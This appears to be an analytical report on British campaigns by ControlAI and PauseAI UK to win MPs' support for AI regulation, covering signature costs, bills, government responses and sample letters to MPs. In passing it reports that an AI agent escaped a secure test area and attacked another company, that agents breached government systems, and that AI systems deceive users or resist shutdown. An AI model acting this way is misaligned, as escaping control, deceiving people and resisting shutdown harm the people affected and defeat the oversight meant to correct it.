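Three staff each working 150 hours a month for 16 months spend 7,200 hours in total. If the emails won five to ten of the 125 signatures, the staff won the other 115 to 120, at a little over 60 hours each. The two methods would then have taken about the same time per signature.

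This result depends heavily on how long an email takes.

| Time to send one email | Total for 10,000 emails | Hours per signature if emails won ten | Hours per signature if emails won five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 167 hours | 17 | 33 |
| 2 minutes | 333 hours | 33 | 67 |
| 5 minutes | 833 hours | 83 | 167 |
| 10 minutes | 1,667 hours | 167 | 333 |

If the emails won ten signatures, they took less time per signature than the briefings as long as each email took under about 3.6 minutes. If they won five, the limit is about 1.8 minutes. Sending the draft unchanged probably takes less time than either limit, while rewriting it takes much longer than both. But individually written emails may also be more persuasive, and ControlAI's figures don't separate them from unchanged drafts.

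The estimate of staff hours per signature can vary just as much. At 200 hours a month, it rises to about 80. If only the 78 or so politicians who signed after a briefing are counted, it is 92. If the equivalent of five of ControlAI's 9 to 15 employees supported the UK work, it is about 100.

The comparison also leaves out the time ControlAI spent building the email tool, finding 50,000 British subscribers and writing to them regularly. The 330 hours don't include MPs' staff time either. If offices spent two minutes on each email, the campaign used another 330 hours at public expense. ControlAI's staff, meanwhile, helped to draft an amendment and a bill as well as collecting signatures.

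Supporters' hours and staff hours aren't interchangeable either. ControlAI could not have turned two spare minutes from each of several thousand people into three policy advisers, so emailing makes sense for a supporter with two minutes to spare even if briefings are more efficient. The comparison matters more to a donor, or to an organiser choosing between mailings and meetings for next month. Even for them, these figures are averages. The next 10,000 emails might win fewer signatures than the first 10,000, or more if they help to secure meetings.

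The briefing figures are not a reliable guide to what volunteers can achieve in meetings. ControlAI's advisers brief politicians for a living, can suggest wording for an amendment and can approach anyone in either House. A volunteer can approach only one MP and may have only one meeting. However, MPs have more reason to see a constituent than a lobbyist, and may take more notice of the constituent. A volunteer's chance of getting a signature could therefore be higher or lower than 48.5%.

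### PauseAI UK's letter and debate

PauseAI UK relies much more on volunteers. About 20 of them each spend more than three hours a month on behind-the-scenes work, and perhaps 100 reliably turn up when asked. Most MPs therefore have no active PauseAI volunteer in their constituency.

The best-known result of PauseAI UK's campaigning is an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in August 2025. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google had promised to be open about who tested its AI models for safety. It then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and published only a short one about a month later. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused the company of breaking its promise and asked it to say who had tested each model and when.

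The letter has 63 signatories from more than ten parties. Volunteers emailed their MPs asking them to sign, but only 14 of the signatories are MPs. Another 22 sit in the Lords and 27 in the devolved legislatures. The emails may have persuaded some of the MPs and devolved members to sign, but they can't account for the peers, whom the organisers presumably approached directly.

Forty of the 63, including 11 of the 14 MPs, were also on ControlAI's list by May 2026. The two campaigns together had therefore reached about 145 politicians, not 188. The lists don't give dates for each person, so it isn't clear which group reached whom first. One group's work may have made the other's easier, or both may have found the same sympathetic people.

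Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after the letter. It gave the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, access to the model before release, which it had reportedly not done for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The letter and the press coverage may have contributed to this change, but Google might have planned it anyway.

In December 2025, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they discuss subjects without deciding anything. PauseAI UK proposed the debate, helped to organise it, sent a memo to every MP and drafted parts of some speeches. The group believes that three MPs, Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam, used its notes. Mohamed later tabled one of the group's proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Lake did not table it but stayed in touch.

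This is fairly good evidence that a small group can shape what MPs say, because the notes came before the speeches and readers can compare the two. It doesn't show that MPs in general were interested. When PauseAI UK showed a documentary about AI legislation in Parliament that October, two MPs, one peer and four or five staff came.

ControlAI also counts MPs' speeches in debates that December, in which some MPs called for a ban on superintelligence, as a sign of its progress. Both groups had briefed or written to some of the same people, so both may deserve credit, but counting the speeches once for each group would overstate what the campaigns have achieved in total.

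### Three constituents from Oxford

PauseAI UK asked supporters to meet their MPs at Westminster in June 2026. It wanted MPs to sign an open letter asking the Prime Minister for a law making AI companies liable when their models enable severe harm, such as a cyberattack on national infrastructure. PauseAI UK gave supporters a tool for requesting a meeting, which it said took 60 seconds, and told them they could fill in a green card if their MP hadn't replied. A dozen people had registered by May.

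Three of the participants lived in the same Oxford constituency and met their MP together. One of them, who had never written to or met an MP before, expected ten minutes and got 45. The MP agreed that safeguards on AI were important but inadequate, though the MP and the constituent often had different worries. The MP had not yet read the letter and did not promise to sign it, but offered to follow up afterwards. The MP signed it some time later.

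The constituent first described the meeting publicly before knowing whether the MP would sign, so this account is less selective than most campaigners' success stories. The meeting is also a good example of how to make a request, because the three asked for one specific thing, the MP had time to think about it, and the signature is easy to verify.

It is harder to say how much the meeting changed, because the constituent did not name the MP and Oxford has two. Anneliese Dodds, the Labour MP for Oxford East, was already on ControlAI's list in May. She had also signed a letter in February asking for strong AI regulation, particularly against tools that can produce sexualised images, according to TheyWorkForYou (2026). Layla Moran, the Liberal Democrat MP for Oxford West and Abingdon, was not on the list.

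If the MP was Dodds, the constituents met someone who had already called for binding regulation and might have signed the new letter if it had been emailed to her. They may still have brought the letter to her attention and persuaded her to support a more specific policy than before. If the MP was Moran, the campaign gained a supporter that ControlAI had not, which would be more impressive. But she might also have been sympathetic already, and there is no comparable MP who got the letter without a meeting.

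Either way, the signature took little time. If each of the three spent five hours on preparation, travel and the meeting, they spent 15 hours in total, a quarter of what ControlAI's staff spent per signature. But that figure covers one success and leaves out participants whose MPs refused to sign or never appeared. If the 12 people who had registered by May each spent five hours, they spent 60 hours, so one signature among them would have matched ControlAI's rate. A signature the MP would have given anyway should not count, so it matters who the MP was.

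### From signatures to a bill

Some MPs who signed ControlAI's statement have also backed an amendment on AI. On 18 March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled new clause 12 (NC12) to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the group's work on it with Sobel. Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored the amendment, including at least two who had signed the statement, John McDonnell and Desmond Swayne. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

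Sobel then introduced a bill on 8 September to ban superintelligence in the UK. ControlAI drafted it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Three days later, over 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, asking him to support the bill and seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November, but ten minute rule bills like this one have very little chance of becoming law when the government opposes them.

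The September letter shows that dozens of parliamentarians would go further than the statement and ask for a ban, but not that the campaign had reached many new people. Stan names five signatories besides Sobel, and all but Floella Benjamin were already on ControlAI's list in May (Robin Butler, McDonnell, Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster). The letter also had about 20 fewer signatures than the statement at Westminster. Some supporters presumably want regulation but not a ban, while others may have missed the letter or become ministers.

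Ben Lake was due to open a debate on regulating advanced AI in the main Commons chamber on 19 November. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes it as the first there on the subject. Lake had signed both ControlAI's statement and PauseAI UK's letter to Hassabis, and had spoken in the Westminster Hall debate the year before. He planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and for Britain to use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek international cooperation.

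Eleven days later, Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This is closer to what the campaigners want than anything the government said in September, though it is a principle rather than a ban.

This may not be the result of two years of campaigning, because events in 2026 gave ministers other reasons to worry. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked another company, and other agents have breached government systems in Australia and the United States. Ministers also hear far more from industry than from campaigners. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. The campaigners may have helped by giving politicians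 a ready-made proposal when the news led them to look for one, much as Friends of the Earth did with climate change, but the government has so far rejected the proposal.

### How much did constituents contribute?

Constituents' contact seems to have played little direct part in the amendment, the bill or the September letter. ControlAI describes its staff working with a few committed MPs on all three. The same names recur, especially Sobel, Lake, McDonnell and Swayne, and nothing suggests that these MPs acted because many constituents had emailed them.

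Emails may have helped indirectly. ControlAI says that recruiting politicians became easier once it had 40 to 50 supporters, partly because they introduced colleagues and partly because more constituents were using its email tool, which made MPs more aware of the problem. ControlAI also says on its website that over 125 politicians support it, in part because of thousands of messages from members of the public. That claim is reasonable if the messages account for five to ten of the signatures.

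An email could also help ControlAI's staff get a meeting where they persuade the MP to sign. The estimate of five to ten would miss this if it counts only MPs who signed because of emails alone. ControlAI could check by comparing how often MPs accepted a briefing if they had received several emails before the invitation with how often they accepted if they had received none. If the MPs who had received emails accepted much more often, emails would probably be more useful than the hours comparison suggests. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because MPs whose constituents send many emails may be more sympathetic anyway.

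Mailing subscribers in only a random half of constituencies would avoid that problem, but the test would miss a small effect. If 7% of MPs in the half without a mailing signed, about 14% in the other half would have to sign for the test to reliably detect the difference. Counting the MPs who accept a meeting would be more sensitive, since more MPs agree to a briefing than go on to sign.

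## How can a constituent put AI risk to an MP, and what can they ask for?

A constituent raising AI risk should probably stick to one concern, cite a source the MP has reason to trust and ask for one thing the MP can do. Such a source has been easier to find since 30 November 2026, when the Prime Minister warned that AI might soon improve itself in ways nobody could be sure of controlling. But the government hasn't promised a law in response, so an MP can now share a constituent's worry without agreeing to act on it.

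### How AI risk differs from most subjects

Most MPs have never had to take a public position on AI risk. This helps a constituent, because such an MP has no earlier position to reverse and may not know that anyone in the constituency cares. But an MP without a view may adopt the party's, and ministers have now published enough on the subject for a Labour MP's office to write a stock reply.

The worst harm that people fear from AI hasn't happened yet, so a busy office can easily put the subject off. This is less of a problem than it was a year ago. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told the Commons about several incidents over the summer in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) did things their operators hadn't intended. Constituents should still choose their examples carefully. The Prime Minister's Office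 said attackers probably used AI tools in a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The attack shows what people can do with AI, but it isn't evidence that AI will escape human control.

Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, so an MP who would rather not act can always quote one who isn't worried. A constituent who claims certainty makes this easier. It is safer to admit the uncertainty and ask for something that would be sensible even if the risk turned out to be small. The directors of the AI Security Institute also admitted uncertainty in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), they were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

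AI risk is also rarely tied to one place, which is a disadvantage because MPs told nfpSynergy that they particularly liked campaigns relevant to their constituency. Constituents can partly make up for this by describing how AI affects their own work, if it does, but they won't convince an MP that superintelligence threatens one constituency more than others. On the other hand, few MPs have local voters who would lose from stricter rules on AI companies, whereas plans for housing or wind farms often have organised opponents nearby. The exceptions are MPs with an AI company or a planned data centre in their constituency.

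### What ControlAI learned from its briefings

By February 2026, Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI had given 140 introductory briefings on superintelligence, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 only to their staff. About 60 involved MPs or their offices, and the rest were with peers and members of the devolved legislatures. She draws her lessons from experience rather than a test, and everyone she briefed had agreed to meet.

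Many of these politicians were unfamiliar with the subject and were very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive their users or resist being shut down, no engineer has programmed them to. A constituent could make this point in a sentence, and it explains why someone might worry about a product whose makers mean no harm.

García Martínez expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react differently, but found that party mattered less than personal background. Some had studied computer science or had a child working in technology, and others had dealt with problems, such as climate change, that also need many countries to cooperate. So it is worth reading an MP's biography before writing.

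Before the campaign began, MPs and staff warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but over 100 parliamentarians later did. A milder version might have attracted even more, though ControlAI didn't offer one to a comparable group. The statement attributes the warning about extinction to Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies. These names may have reassured politicians, but everyone saw the same text, so it is impossible to tell how much difference they made. García Martínez also thinks politicians trust competence more than confidence, and that an advocate who changes the message to please each party will be found out.

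The most useful lesson for a volunteer is to make the request early. One parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" ControlAI now mentions possible next steps earlier in the conversation. A constituent at a surgery has even less time than a professional lobbyist, so they should make the request in the first few minutes and leave most of the explanation until the MP asks for it.

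ControlAI also advises campaigners to decide beforehand which parts of a proposal are essential and which they would give up. For instance, someone who wants a ban on superintelligence could decide whether they would settle for an MP's offer to ask ministers about safety testing.

### The government's position

Until this autumn, ministers usually answered questions about superintelligence by describing their approach to AI in general. They want existing regulators to oversee most AI systems at the point of use, with a medical regulator overseeing AI in medicine, for example. When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, a minister pointed to a planned bill on regulation for growth, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

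Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government rejected both Alex Sobel's bill and September's letter supporting it, but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Later that month, Narayan (2026) assured a Commons committee by letter that the government was considering "the full range of potential interventions".

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan gave an audience at Labour's conference another reason for not legislating, which was that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already. He said that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop the most advanced language models. John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, said that this overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on other people's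 work without permission risks being sued, but has probably not committed a crime. A shortage of data centres is also not a ban, and a company could avoid the copyright problem by buying licences.

On 30 November Andy Burnham went further than his ministers had, setting out four principles for AI in answer to questions from the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that regularly questions the Prime Minister. The principles were that people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should be a force for good that stays out of the hands of bad actors.

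Burnham wants other countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" along these lines while Britain chairs the G20 next year, and he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute has also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations". A constituent can therefore make the case for concern entirely from government sources. However, Burnham only asked AI companies to be transparent and announced no bill to require it.

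### A ban on superintelligence

Sobel's bill is based on ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't depend on a comparison with human experts. Anyone who developed such a system deliberately or recklessly could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

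The main argument for a ban is that it has to come before the technology. Sobel argues in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that nobody could control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. If that is right, a law passed after one is built would be useless. The draft also bans work on getting AI systems to do AI research largely by themselves, a development Burnham called a "dangerous tipping point". A British law would affect at least one leading developer, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

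The main argument against the bill is that most of the other leading developers are in the United States and China. A ban in Britain alone might just move research abroad. Sobel accepts that it may not produce an international agreement, but says it would force the government to confront the threat.

The draft is also very broad. It treats work meant to make AI better at breaking into computers as a step towards superintelligence and rules out good intentions as a defence, which could catch researchers who look for security holes to fix them. The ban on automated research might catch work that AI companies already do, since they use AI to help build their next models. Supporters would say that the ban is meant to stop this work.

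A constituent should check the bill's current stage on Parliament's website before mentioning it. An MP who supports a ban can say so in a debate or write to the Prime Minister, whatever happens to this bill.

### Liability for severe harm

PauseAI UK's letter to the Prime Minister asks for a liability law. The group argues that companies which profit from creating a catastrophic risk should pay when things go wrong, which would give them a reason to be careful. An MP can agree with this without having an opinion on superintelligence, and the law wouldn't need updating every time the technology changed. A liability law may therefore appeal to an MP who finds a ban extreme.

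But liability works only if the company can afford to pay and somebody is alive to sue it, so it would do nothing after a catastrophe that killed most people. A company that would go bankrupt after a large disaster also faces no greater financial penalty for an enormous one. Victims might struggle to prove which model an attacker used, or to enforce a judgment against a developer overseas. Some developers might respond by withdrawing useful products from Britain.

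Constituents should check the campaign's main example before repeating it. PauseAI UK says one person used commercially available AI to breach nine Mexican government agencies and steal the personal data of 195 million citizens. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so 195 million is probably the number of records, not people. An MP's researcher could easily spot this and might then doubt the rest of the letter.

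### A general AI bill

Labour has not yet kept its manifesto promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. By January 2026 the government had published neither a consultation nor a draft law, as a peer complained in a debate recorded by Westminster Brief. Sobel blames competing priorities for the delay in the LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

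The promise makes this the easiest of the three requests for a Labour MP to support. It also has recent backing from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which is made up of seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat MPs. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in how Britain deals with AI. For example, the government has no statutory power to examine models, AI companies have no general duty to report incidents, and nobody has the power to stop a dangerous system. One bill could deal with all of these.

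Ministers reply that regulators who know their own industries are better placed to judge how people use AI. That argument is reasonable for AI used in hospitals or banks, but weaker for a system that causes harm before anyone has bought it, as agents did this summer during testing. A law written now could also soon be out of date, or put companies off investing in Britain.

Asking for "an AI bill" is too vague. An MP can support one without saying what should be in it, and the government could keep its promise with a weak law. A constituent would do better to ask their MP to raise one of the ten gaps the committee identified. The government normally responds to a committee's report within two months, so an MP who raises a gap before mid-January might influence what ministers say about it.

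### The reply a constituent is likely to get

A Labour backbencher's reply might look something like this. It is an invented example, based on what ministers have published.

> Thank you for writing to me about the risks of advanced AI. AI could improve people's lives and help our economy grow, but it is developing quickly and brings serious risks. The Government believes existing regulators are best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Our AI Security Institute studies the most advanced models and works closely with partners abroad. Ministers have not ruled out any options. The Prime Minister has said that humans must remain in control of AI, and he will make this a priority for Britain's G20 presidency. I will continue to follow the issue closely.

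Most of the second paragraph follows a written answer in Goldsmith and Wood's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The peer Zac Goldsmith had asked which governments Britain was talking to about the dangers of superintelligence, but the word "superintelligence" did not appear in the answer. But according to an older answer, in Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". An opposition MP's reply would probably criticise the government more.

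If the constituent writes back to ask what the government is doing about superintelligence, they will probably get the same paragraphs again. MPs also struggle to get direct answers. In July 2025, one asked whether ministers would give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. The reply, in Clark's *AI Security Institute* (2025), praised existing regulators but didn't answer yes or no.

A better follow-up asks for a fact. Ministers have said that the Institute tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers (Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an answer about mandatory testing). That leaves an obvious question, which the standard reply doesn't answer:

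> Has any AI company refused or limited the Institute's access to a model before release, and what could the Government do if one did?

Google reportedly didn't give the Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, so the question isn't hypothetical. If the government could do nothing in such a case, then independent checks, the third of Burnham's principles, happen only when the companies being checked agree to them. The MP can send the question to Narayan or table it as a written question.

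### An example letter

This letter is from an invented constituent who works at a hospital. It uses one source, the Prime Minister's announcement of 30 November, and asks a backbencher for one action.

> Dear [MP's name],
>
> I live in Mill Road and look after computer systems at our local hospital. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, we will have to report a serious cyberattack within 24 hours.
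>
> I am worried that AI companies have no similar duty when one of their own systems gets out of control and breaks into somebody else's. On 30 November the Prime Minister said that AI developers should report incidents quickly, but he didn't say that the law would require it.
>
> Would you please table a written question asking whether the Government will make this a legal duty, and when? If you would rather not, I would be grateful to know why.
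>
> Yours sincerely,
> [Full name, address and telephone number]

The letter is about 130 words long, and a stock reply about AI in general would clearly fail to answer it. It doesn't mention superintelligence, so a constituent who is mainly worried about that would do better to say so, perhaps by adding that much more capable systems might permanently escape human control. ControlAI's experience suggests that this won't necessarily put an MP off, and an MP who discovers the real concern later may feel misled.

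If the MP is a minister, the last paragraph has to change.

> I understand that as a minister you can't table a question. Would you please send this letter to Kanishka Narayan, ask him whether the Government will make this a legal duty, and forward me his reply?

Constituents need a different argument for an MP who thinks warnings about AI are exaggerated, and they can also ask for less. Narayan's statement about the summer's incidents is a good source because he opposes a ban and is clearly not a campaigner.

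> The AI minister told the Commons on 7 September that AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. Even if you feel that people exaggerate the dangers of AI, would you please ask him how many such incidents companies have reported to the Government this year?

A sceptical MP can ask this without conceding anything, since a low number would support their own view. If the number is high, or the government doesn't know, the constituent has a reason to write again.

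If an MP already agrees, the constituent can leave out the argument and ask for something more demanding, such as another debate like Ben Lake's in November.

> Thank you for signing September's letter to the Prime Minister about superintelligence. Would you please apply for a debate on the Business Committee's report of 18 November and use it to ask ministers whether they will require AI companies to report serious incidents?

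If the MP says no, the constituent can fall back on the written question.
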